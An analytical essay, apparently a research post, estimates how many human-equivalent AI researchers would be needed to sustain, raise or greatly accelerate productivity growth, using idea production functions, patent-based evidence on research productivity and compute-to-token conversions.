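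To study each step separately, they matched patents to confidential census records of nearly all private American employers outside farming, from 1977 to 2021. They used patents to measure ideas. Because many patents are trivial, they also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and citations from other firms.

The results depend on which firms are included. Between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose by about half across all firms in the research surveys, but fell among companies listed on the stock market, which earlier studies often relied on. Listed companies' share of American patents also shrank from 63% to 55%, so studies limited to them miss a growing part of American invention.

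Fort and colleagues then followed individual firms. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.5% at the start of the period and 4.6% at the end. They also checked whether the average firm was producing fewer ideas than its research effort would predict, and found a clear long-term decline in only 2 of 18 comparisons. But one of these was the most direct test, which compares patent counts with research spending.

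For the second step, they compared the growth of each firm's patent stock with the growth of its sales per worker. In 1977–1982, firms whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. If patents had simply become easier to get, this link should have weakened. The link is still only a correlation, since firms that are doing well may also patent more.

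The growth common to all patenting firms, after accounting for their patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to roughly its level in the late 1970s. The table below breaks down the total sales growth of patenting firms, in percentage points over each five-year period. The last column is mostly this common growth, and the rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

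| Period | Total sales growth | From patents | From employment | From other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

The peak in 1987–1992 is partly an artifact, because the data on financial firms begin in 1992.

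Patents contributed between 1 and 4 points in every period, with no upward trend, although research spending roughly tripled. This contradicts Bloom and colleagues less than the paper's title suggests, because Fort and colleagues count patents, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. For example, a firm that owns 100 patents and adds 10 a year, then later owns 400 and adds 40, grows its patent stock by 10% a year both times. If its research spending has tripled in between, it gets a third more patents per dollar. But each dollar brings only a third as much percentage growth, which is what Bloom and colleagues mean by falling research productivity.

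Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents per year need not mean faster growth of the patent stock. They add that the national stock grew faster over the period, though with large swings. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, would have stayed constant only if that growth rate had tripled, as research spending did.

### Would more ideas still bring more growth?

The Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, applies these findings to AI in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. It argues that even millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom, because a shortage of ideas may not be what has held growth back. How much this raises the amount of AI research labor needed depends on why the common growth fell.

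If the causes have nothing to do with ideas, each new idea still adds as much growth as before, but the economy starts from a lower base. Suppose ideas add 1.5 percentage points to yearly TFP growth and an unrelated drag subtracts half a point. To get back to 1.5%, ideas would have to grow a third faster. That would take an immediate increase in research effort of a third if λ is 1, or 47% if λ is 0.75. If progress makes ideas harder to find, effort would also have to grow faster from then on.

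Fort and colleagues suggest another possibility, that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas. A new idea could then help its owner as much as ever while adding less to the economy. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, report a pattern in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018 that would fit this. Firms' returns on research rose sharply, but research also became obsolete faster and technological rivalry increased, so some of one firm's gain may have been another's loss.

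If half of an idea's benefit once went to other firms and half of that has since disappeared, each idea now adds three quarters as much to national growth as before. The same boost to growth would take a third more ideas, so the added research effort would have to be at least a third larger.

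## How many extra researchers would each target take?

If growth in human research slows, keeping productivity growing at its present rate would take about 4 million human-equivalent AI researchers after ten years. Achieving a century of progress in a decade would take about 11 billion. These figures are based on the values introduced earlier, with a λ of 0.75, a β of 2.4, and research effort growing by 4% a year to produce TFP growth of 1.25%. They are also based on the assumption that AI work fully substitutes for human work, so they don't account for any limits from experiments and equipment.

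The idea production function gives answers as multiples of today's research effort. To convert these into numbers of researchers, MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a world total of about ten million. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* gives 1,486 full-time-equivalent researchers per million people in 2023, which comes to about 12 million. Haak, Ayan and Ginther (2021), in *How many Researchers are there in the World*, give possible counts of 14 million full-time equivalents or 97 million people who do research as a primary or secondary part of their job. A full-time-equivalent count suits the equation better because S measures the amount of research work. Using 14 million instead of ten million would raise every headcount below by 40%.

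The parameter values come from American data. Applying them to the world's researchers assumes that research effort worldwide grows about as fast as American effort has.

### Holding today's rate of progress

To keep TFP growing at 1.25%, total research effort has to grow by 4% a year. The number of human researchers is currently growing fast enough to achieve this without AI. The UN Statistics Division reports that it grew by 4.4% a year from 2015 to 2023.

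Most of that growth came from a rising share of people doing research. Researchers per million people rose from 1,141 to 1,486, or about 3.4% a year, while population growth added only about one percentage point. The share rose in rich countries too. In the average OECD country, researchers went from 0.8% of employment in 2015 to 1.1% in 2024, according to the OECD (2026). If the share leveled off, the number of human researchers would grow only as fast as the population, which is growing about 1% a year and slowing.

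Headcounts do not show such a slowdown yet, but research spending in rich countries is growing more slowly than 4%. Across OECD member countries, it rose by 2.6% after inflation in both 2023 and 2024 (OECD, 2026). In 2024, it rose by 3.4% in the United States and 0.4% in the European Union. Research effort is usually measured as spending divided by skilled wages, so it grows even more slowly if those wages rise faster than prices.

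If growth in human research dropped to 1% a year immediately and AI supplied no labor, TFP growth would slip to about 1.0% after ten years and 0.8% after thirty. To prevent this, total effort would need to reach 1.48 times today's level after ten years (1.04^10). Human researchers would supply 1.10 of that (1.01^10) and AI the remaining 0.38, or 3.8 million researchers. After thirty years, total effort would need to be 3.24 times today's level, with humans supplying 1.35 and AI 1.90.

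| Yearly growth of human research | AI researchers needed after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.4 million | 3.9 million | 8.2 million |
| 2% | 2.6 million | 7.1 million | 14.3 million |
| 1% | 3.8 million | 9.7 million | 19.0 million |
| 0% | 4.8 million | 11.9 million | 22.4 million |

With human research growing by 1%, AI would have to supply only about 300,000 researchers in the first year. It would reach parity after about 24 years.

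To keep the rate of progress constant, the AI workforce would have to keep growing indefinitely, just as a human one would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems that do AI research, describes efficiency gains as "population growth for AI labor", because they let the same computers run more AI researchers.

### Restoring 2% growth

Raising TFP growth from 1.25% to 2% means making progress 1.6 times as fast. Because of duplication, this takes more than 1.6 times the effort:

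1.6^(1/0.75) ≈ 1.9

Research effort would therefore have to jump immediately to about 1.9 times its present level, which means adding nearly 9 million AI researchers. After the jump, effort has to grow by β times the target rate divided by λ:

2.4 × 2% / 0.75 = 6.4% a year

After ten years, total effort would be about 3.5 times today's. AI would supply 20 million researchers if human research kept growing by 4% a year, or 24 million if it grew by 1%. After thirty years, total effort would be 12 times today's, and AI would supply about 88 million researchers at the 4% rate or 107 million at the 1% rate.

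If human research grows by 1% a year, after thirty years AI would have to supply more than five times as many researchers to sustain 2% growth as to hold the present rate of 1.25%. Raising growth to 2% nearly doubles the total research effort required at the start, and faster compounding nearly doubles it again over the thirty years.

Research effort could instead grow by 6.4% a year from today, without the jump. TFP growth would still approach 2%, but it would take about 20 years to get halfway there and about 50 years to reach 1.9%.

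### A century of progress in a decade

For a large acceleration, it helps to compare two paths through the same technologies. On the ordinary path, research effort grows as it has in the past. On the fast path, the world reaches each level of technology in the same order but makes progress k times as fast. When technology is at some level A, the two paths satisfy

ordinary growth = α × (ordinary effort)^λ × A^(−β)

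k × ordinary growth = α × (fast effort)^λ × A^(−β)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes α and A^(−β), because both are the same on the two paths. The result is

fast effort = k^(1/λ) × ordinary effort at the same level of technology

To fit a century of progress into a decade, k must be 10. With λ at 0.75, the fast path takes 21.5 times the ordinary effort throughout. On the first day, that means 21.5 times today's effort, or about 205 million AI researchers alongside ten million people. By the end of the decade, the world has the technology it would ordinarily have reached after a century, when research effort would have grown about 50-fold (1.04^100). The effort required is then 21.5 × 50.5, or about 1,090 times today's, which is 10.9 billion researchers, more than the number of people alive.

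In between, research effort has to grow by 48% a year, because each year on the fast path covers ten years of ordinary 4% growth. If the AI workforce stopped growing at the end of the decade, the rate of progress would halve in a little over three years.

Compressing the century into a decade also takes more total work. The ordinary century uses about 13 billion researcher-years and the fast decade about 27 billion. Duplication accounts for the whole difference, so if λ were 1, both would take the same number of researcher-years.

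#### MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a lower figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, although they use the same equation and the same values. They begin with the 21.5-fold jump, then let effort grow by ten times the usual rate, or 40% a year. Over ten years this gives

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

The gap between 620 and 1,090 comes from compounding. Growth of 4% a year amounts to 48% over ten years, not 40%.

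An instant 21.5-fold jump is unrealistic, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate how fast effort would have to grow if it rose smoothly from its starting level. This gives their figure of around 100% a year, which multiplies effort by about 1,000 over the decade.

Integrating the equation provides a check. Rearranging it and adding up both sides over time gives

final A^β − initial A^β = α × β × (the sum of S^λ over time)

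The technology the world reaches therefore depends only on the running total of S^λ. If today's effort counts as 1, the ordinary path accumulates 610 over a century, and a smooth ramp has to accumulate the same total in ten years. Growth of 100% a year accumulates only 346, which the ordinary path would reach in a little over 80 years. Reaching 610 takes growth of about 119% a year, which multiplies effort by about 2,560 over the decade.

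The smooth ramp starts slowly and has to catch up, so it ends at a higher level than the path with the jump. By its final day, progress runs at 19 times the ordinary rate instead of ten.

The difference from MacAskill and Moorhouse's 100% probably comes from the size of the time steps. Solving the equation in one-year steps, with each year's effort set at its year-end level, gives about 94 years of progress for 100% growth. The same method also matches their finding that if effort grows fivefold every year, technology improves about 50-fold in a decade, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Yearly steps give 49-fold, while exact integration gives about 33-fold, or about 280 years.

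MacAskill and Moorhouse's main conclusion still holds after the correction. They round the requirement to 1,000-fold, then raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. The corrected requirement of 2,560-fold is still below 10,000-fold, but the allowance is now fourfold instead of tenfold. As for supply, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that current trends could multiply the number of artificial researchers by 18 in a bit more than a year.

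Their decade begins around parity, so the multiples above also show roughly how much AI labor would have to grow from that point.

### How duplication changes the answer

The choice of λ matters far more for achieving a century of progress in a decade than for restoring 2% growth. In the table below, each λ is paired with a β that fits the same history, in which research effort grew by 4% a year and TFP by 1.25%. Multiples are relative to today's research effort.

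| λ | β | Jump needed for 2% growth | Century in a decade, first day | Century in a decade, last day | Smooth ramp, last day | Yearly growth on smooth ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 10 | 500 | 850 | 96% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 21.5 | 1,090 | 2,560 | 119% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 100 | 5,050 | 25,000 | 176% |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the effort needed for a century of progress in a decade by ten, or by about 30 if effort ramps up smoothly. For the 2% growth target, it only raises the initial jump in effort from 1.6-fold to 2.6-fold, and effort then has to grow by 6.4% a year whatever λ is. A λ of 0.5 is probably close to the lowest plausible value, since MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Jones and Williams that supports a higher one.

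The right λ may also depend on how quickly the researchers arrive. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be worse if a country tries to double its research in one year than if it expands gradually. A λ estimated from decades of slow growth in research could therefore be too high if AI researchers arrive suddenly. They also note that Kremer (1993) considered a λ above 1, which would mean that researchers make each other more productive.

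In AI software, λ may exceed 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses Whitfill's values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With that λ, making progress ten times as fast takes only about five times the effort. Unlike other fields, which have to get extra AI labor from outside, AI software can supply its own as it improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. With Whitfill's values, the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty of further progress, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%.

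### When β matters

β does not appear in the rule for the fast path. The rule still accounts for rising difficulty, but it does so through the growth of research effort on the ordinary path. If effort had to grow 50-fold to produce a century of progress, that growth already reflects how much harder the work became. Someone who knows the ordinary path can speed it up without knowing β.

A target such as "2% a year" is not defined relative to an ordinary path, so we need β to work out how difficult it is to meet. The table below shows how much the answer varies across the estimates discussed earlier. The last column assumes that human research grows by 1% a year and expresses AI labor as a multiple of today's workforce.

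| Source of the estimate | β/λ | Effort growth for 1.25% TFP growth | Effort growth for 2% TFP growth | AI labor after 30 years for 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for researchers' falling ability | 0.93 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.07 |
| Standard estimate, no duplication | 3.1 | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.8 |
| Standard estimate, λ = 0.75 | 3.2 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 1.9 |
| Statistical fit to American data | 4.0 | 5.0% | 8.0% | 3.0 |

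Ekerdt and Wu's ability-adjusted estimate is an outlier. If it is right, 1% annual growth in human research would almost sustain the present rate of progress without AI, leaving a shortfall of only about 700,000 researchers after thirty years. The 1% must then refer to growth in researchers of constant ability.

### How past research growth changes the answer

The rule for the fast path leaves out β, but the difficulty is still uncertain because economists also disagree about how fast research effort has grown. The next table applies the rule to several measures for the whole economy and to two fields. One pair of columns covers twenty years of progress in two years, and the other covers a century of progress in a decade. Both pairs show the effort needed at the end as a multiple of today's.

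| Measure of past research effort | Yearly growth | 20 years in 2, λ = 1 | 20 years in 2, λ = 0.75 | Century in a decade, λ = 1 | Century in a decade, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American researchers, adjusted for ability | 1.4% | 13 | 28 | 40 | 87 |
| Researchers in the OECD, China and Russia | 3.1% | 18 | 40 | 210 | 460 |
| American research effort, rounded | 4.0% | 22 | 47 | 500 | 1,090 |
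| New drugs | 6.0% | 32 | 69 | 3,400 | 7,300 |
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 37 | 80 | 7,200 | 15,500 |

The growth rate for the OECD, China and Russia comes from the online appendix by Bloom and colleagues, where the number of researchers rises 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. The 6.0% for drugs comes from the same appendix.

For the economy as a whole, a century of progress in a decade would take between 87 and 1,090 times today's research effort at the same λ. Changing λ between 0.5 and 1 gives a narrower range. The estimates differ this much because small differences in the yearly growth rate compound over a hundred years. Over twenty years they compound less, and the estimates for the whole economy differ by less than a factor of two.

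The multiples for drugs and chips refer to each field's own researchers. Multiplying them by the world's ten million researchers would overstate the total, because only a small share of those researchers work on either. The multiple for chips is the largest here despite their low β, because repeating the industry's past progress faster would also require repeating its rapid expansion of research. For chips, the twenty-year columns are more informative than the century columns, which go far beyond the data. Doubling every two years for a century would multiply density by about a million billion.

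### Which century, and what makes research harder

The result also depends on what "a century of progress" means. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean a century in which research effort keeps growing at its past rate, so that technology improves about 3.5-fold. If growth in human research effort slowed to 1% a year and AI added nothing, technology would improve only about twofold over the coming century. Compressing that slower century into a decade would take 58 times today's effort (21.5 × 1.01^100) instead of 1,090 times.

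The rule for the fast path also assumes that past progress makes research harder. If research productivity instead falls with time, as Klüppel and Knott's results suggest, a fast decade would add only ten years of difficulty instead of a hundred. Progress at ten times the ordinary rate would still take 21.5 times today's effort at first, but effort would then need to grow by only 4% a year. By the end of the decade, it would be 32 times today's level, or about 320 million researchers instead of 10.9 billion.

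## How is computing power converted into a number of AI researchers?

At the end of 2025, the world's newest AI chips could have done the work of about 14 million human researchers, if companies had used a plausible share of them for research. Other defensible assumptions give estimates from 110,000 to 450 million. These estimates cover only work that AI systems can already do, so they don't mean that AI had overtaken the world's roughly ten million human researchers.

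The conversion starts from how much text the chips can produce, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

AI researchers = tokens per year × share of chips running models × share of that used for research / tokens per researcher-year

### From chips to researcher-years

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the first quantity for the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, an openly available model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 was in August 2025. For each request, it calculates how long the chips need to do the arithmetic and how long they need to move data in and out of memory. It then lowers the theoretical speeds to match 111 real test runs.

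The number of AI researchers the chips can run depends heavily on how much text the model has to read. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, they produce 6 billion. With 128,000, they produce only 500 million, because the model has to process the whole input and then refer back to it for every new token. Research that requires many papers or a large program in the input therefore gets much less output from the same chips.

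Only some of the chips run finished models, since companies also need them for training and experiments. In an earlier calculation, from late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models. The example below assumes that 10% of the computing power running models goes to research, with a range of 3% to 30%, but this is a guess.

The last step is to estimate how many tokens it takes to replace a researcher's work. Epoch AI offers two methods. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, which comes to around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses the number of tokens a model needs to complete a task. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens per workday. The second method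 suits this purpose better because it compares completed tasks, whereas a token of human thought may be worth more or less than a token from a model. With 230 working days a year, it gives 184 million to 1.84 billion tokens per researcher-year.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips | 500 million | 6 billion | 20 billion |
| Share of chips running models | 44% | 44% | 44% |
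| Share of that used for research | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Research tokens per second | 6.6 million | 264 million | 2.6 billion |
| Tokens per human workday | 8 million | 2.5 million | 800,000 |
| Human-equivalent AI researchers | 110,000 | 14 million | 450 million |

The low column combines all the pessimistic values and the high column all the optimistic ones, so the true number is more likely to be near the middle than at either end. Capacity has grown since then, and Epoch AI expects output from a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would raise the middle estimate to about 49 million by the end of 2026. Adding the other 60% of the world's AI computing power would raise it further.

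The tokens-per-workday figure is the least reliable number in the table. METR's tasks are well-defined software work, whereas much of research is deciding what to work on. A model that fails half of its attempts also needs at least twice as many tokens for each useful result, and someone has to find the failures.

Token use may be a poor measure of finished work. Epoch AI estimates from a report on Meta's 85,000 employees that each used about 1 million output tokens a day. If 800,000 to 8 million tokens equal one person's workday, each employee would have gained the equivalent of between 0.125 and 1.25 full-time colleagues. Some of those tokens may have done that much work, but the count alone can't establish it. The newest models also can't yet replace staff on ordinary office tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 test in which none of six models, including Claude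 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the group's standard for an employee on its own work.

### Published estimates of digital workers

Epoch AI used both of its token rates to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy in late 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, and GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing this output by human thinking speed gives 80 million workers, and dividing it by the tokens used on METR's tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

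An older method divides computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's chips matched only about 100,000 brains, roughly a seventieth of the token-based estimate. Working around the clock, those brains would cover about 300,000 eight-hour shifts a day, which narrows the gap but still leaves it large. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very uncertain.

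A later estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits AI chip production. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on a frontier model, or billions on efficient open models. Delays in building data centers could mean these numbers are reached later.

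An agent can run for 8,760 hours a year, while a person who works 230 eight-hour days works 1,840. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, 33 to 171 million agents running at once would do the work of about 160 to 810 million people. This capacity would cover all kinds of work, and research would get only part of it.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company alone will use 6% of its computing power to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives the thinking time of 50 million people, not counting the model's greater ability or the extra hours it can run at night.

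Even the lower numbers are large compared with the AI research workforce. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, soon after AI can fully automate AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. The same chips would increase the research workforce by a much smaller proportion if they were spread across all of science.

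### MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold growth

Over time, the growth rate of the AI workforce matters more than its size. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of fixed ability falls about 10-fold a year. Together, these estimates imply that the AI workforce grows about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows 4%.

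The claim that the AI research workforce is growing about 600 times faster than the human one compares annual growth of 2,400% with growth of 4%. This exaggerates the difference somewhat because growth compounds. At 25-fold a year, the AI workforce doubles every two and a half months, while the human one doubles every 17 or 18 years. The AI workforce therefore doubles about 80 times as often.

The 10-fold figure comes mainly from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the figure with a rule of thumb that doubling "effective" training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. Effective training compute counts both larger training runs and better algorithms, and has also grown at least 10-fold a year. They leave out improvements made after the main training run, such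 as better prompting and tool use, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

Their slower and faster cases use the same multiplication. The table shows growth per year, as a multiple.

| Case | Training compute | Algorithms | Compute for running models | AI research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | at least 25 |
| Next decade, no feedback loop | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 12 |
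| Next decade, with feedback loop | 2.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Decade after parity, conservative | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Decade after parity, aggressive | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |

In the conservative case, there is no feedback loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms they run on, and limits on electrical power have already stopped training runs from growing. AI research effort still grows 5-fold a year for ten years, or about ten million-fold in total.

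#### Growth in computing power

The 2.5-fold figure has held up well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that this rate began in 2024, after a surge in 2023. The total computing power in use has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI, because the stock was small when sales began to grow rapidly. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the total will slow towards the same rate.

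Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents read long inputs, so memory speed often limits them more than arithmetic speed does. Raw computing power counts only arithmetic operations, so it doesn't reflect improvements in memory.

A single company's computing power can also grow faster than the world total for a while. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. But much of that growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once the top companies hold most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production.

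#### Growth in efficiency

The 10-fold figure is much less certain, although prices at first seem to confirm it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that prices had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

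Some of the fall in prices may come from providers cutting their profit margins or buying chips that do more work per dollar, rather than from more efficient models. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Better chips also contribute to the 2.5-fold growth in computing power, so multiplying that growth by the fall in prices counts part of the hardware improvement twice.

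Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of hardware improvements on the prices of open models. Because that estimate rests on a few models over a short period, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools it with three estimates based on training, which gives about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5.

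If efficiency grows 2.5- to 3.2-fold a year and capacity grows 2.5- to 4.6-fold, the AI workforce grows about 6- to 15-fold a year. This is well below 25-fold but above the conservative figure of 5-fold, and far faster than any human workforce has ever grown.

#### How long chips and power can keep up

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power, chip production, data or communication speed between chips. They also assume that the computing power for running models grows 10,000-fold over a decade, or 2.5-fold a year.

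If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, increasing computing power 2.5-fold a year would require spending to grow 68% a year, or about 177-fold over a decade. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is already nearly $1 trillion a year, so annual spending would come to exceed the present output of the world economy. In the conservative case, where computing power doubles each year, spending would rise 19-fold, to about a sixth of present world output. That is enormous but possible, especially if AI makes the economy larger or speeds up chip design.

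Physical supply could slow growth sooner. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and the four largest designers of AI chips already took more than 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. They have little left to buy from other industries, so further growth needs new factories.

### More copies or better ones

In the 25-fold estimate, every improvement in training counts as an increase in the number of equally able researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this conservative because AI companies could instead run "fewer but smarter" models, and the best human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their peers.

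A company can use an efficiency gain to run more copies of a model or to run a better model, but not both. Suppose last year's best model now costs a tenth as much to run. A company that keeps using it can run ten times as many copies on the same chips. If the company instead switches to this year's best model, which costs as much per token as last year's did when it was new, it gets no extra copies. The number of frontier-level researchers then grows only as fast as computing capacity, or 2.5- to 4.6-fold a year, while each of them becomes more able. Nobody has a good estimate of how many additional researchers a given gain in ability is worth.

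In some kinds of research, no rate exists for converting computing power into a number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. If research effort were a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which is implausible. Similarly, if a model can't find the idea that a field needs, the field gains little when a million copies of that model become affordable. When old capabilities get cheaper, they add research effort only where they were already useful but too expensive to use widely.

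The distinction also makes price trends a poor guide to research output. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using more expensive models, so the price of achieving an old benchmark score can fall sharply while frontier work stays expensive.

### Duplication among copies

A million copies of one model may all try the same promising idea. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies of today's models have highly correlated biases and that AI teams have much less variety than human ones. This could slow research even if every copy were extremely able. For example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

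Correlated errors could greatly reduce the benefit of running more copies of an AI model. When many people estimate how well an experiment will work and their errors are independent, averaging 1,000 estimates is far more accurate than averaging ten. By a standard statistical formula, if the errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 1,000 estimates is only about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. Research involves more than averaging guesses, but extra copies can have similarly little benefit whenever they choose among projects for the same reasons.

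More duplication among copies would mean a lower λ. But Trammell doubts that λ stays constant for a very large workforce, because a constant λ implies that enough researchers could speed up progress without limit. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to test each change before designing the next.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling, which depends on how well researchers can divide up the work and combine the results. Effective research effort is the smaller of the ceiling and the actual workforce. Suppose AI labor grows 5-fold a year but the ceiling only 2-fold. Once the workforce reaches the ceiling, effective effort also grows only 2-fold a year, and the extra AI researchers add nothing.

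AI teams also have advantages that could raise the ceiling. Their members can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, and thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Today's low variety is partly a choice, since a company can give copies different instructions, data or training.

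The speed of the copies matters as well as their number. If λ is 0.75, a laboratory that runs 50 times as many copies makes progress about 19 times as fast. If it instead runs the same number of copies 50 times as fast, the thinking part of research speeds up by the full factor of 50, because the copies can learn from each result before choosing the next step. The million fast copies in the AI 2027 forecast would therefore duplicate less work than 50 million slow ones.

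No one has measured λ for AI researchers. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Each group would start from the same level of technology, so the experiment could separate duplication from rising difficulty much better than historical data can.

### Competition for the same computers

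Research has to compete for chips with everything else people use AI for. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. It also finds that OpenAI used about half of its share to serve customers and about half for research and development. Most of the research and development half goes to training and experiments, so it isn't a measure of AI research labor either.

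Other demand is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that total token use grows about 10-fold a year, while capacity to produce tokens with a fixed model grows 3.4-fold. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple can, this group alone would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. With the longest inputs, all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce only 500 million output tokens per second.

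A shortage would raise prices, but research organizations could probably afford to pay more. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, a researcher-year of AI labor costs between $1,840 and $18,400. A software engineer paid $50 to $100 an hour costs $92,000 to $184,000 for the same hours. If the AI did the same work, token prices could rise at least fivefold before its labor cost as much as the engineer's.

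The share of computing power going to research can also rise, so AI research labor grows faster than total capacity for a time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. Such growth can't last long, because a use that takes 1% of a company's computing power and doubles every month would need all of it in less than seven months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the company's total capacity.

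### How soon AI would match the human workforce

Suppose AI now supplies 1% of human research effort, or about 100,000 human-equivalent researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same number as an illustrative starting point, and think AI will likely match human research effort within two decades, and possibly well within one. The table shows how long AI research effort would take to match today's human workforce and then reach 1,000 times its size.

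| Yearly growth of AI research effort | Years to match today's human workforce | Years to reach 1,000 times it |
|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 16.6 |

The 10-fold row is near the middle of the 6- to 15-fold range that the 2026 data support. Even with 2-fold growth, AI would add more than enough labor to maintain today's rate of progress. If human research grew by only 1% a year, the AI workforce would be slightly too small for the first three years and larger than necessary from the fourth. If the AI workforce doubled every year for a decade after parity, it would grow about 1,000-fold, which meets MacAskill and Moorhouse's requirement for a century of progress in a decade but falls short of the corrected requirement of 2,560-fold.

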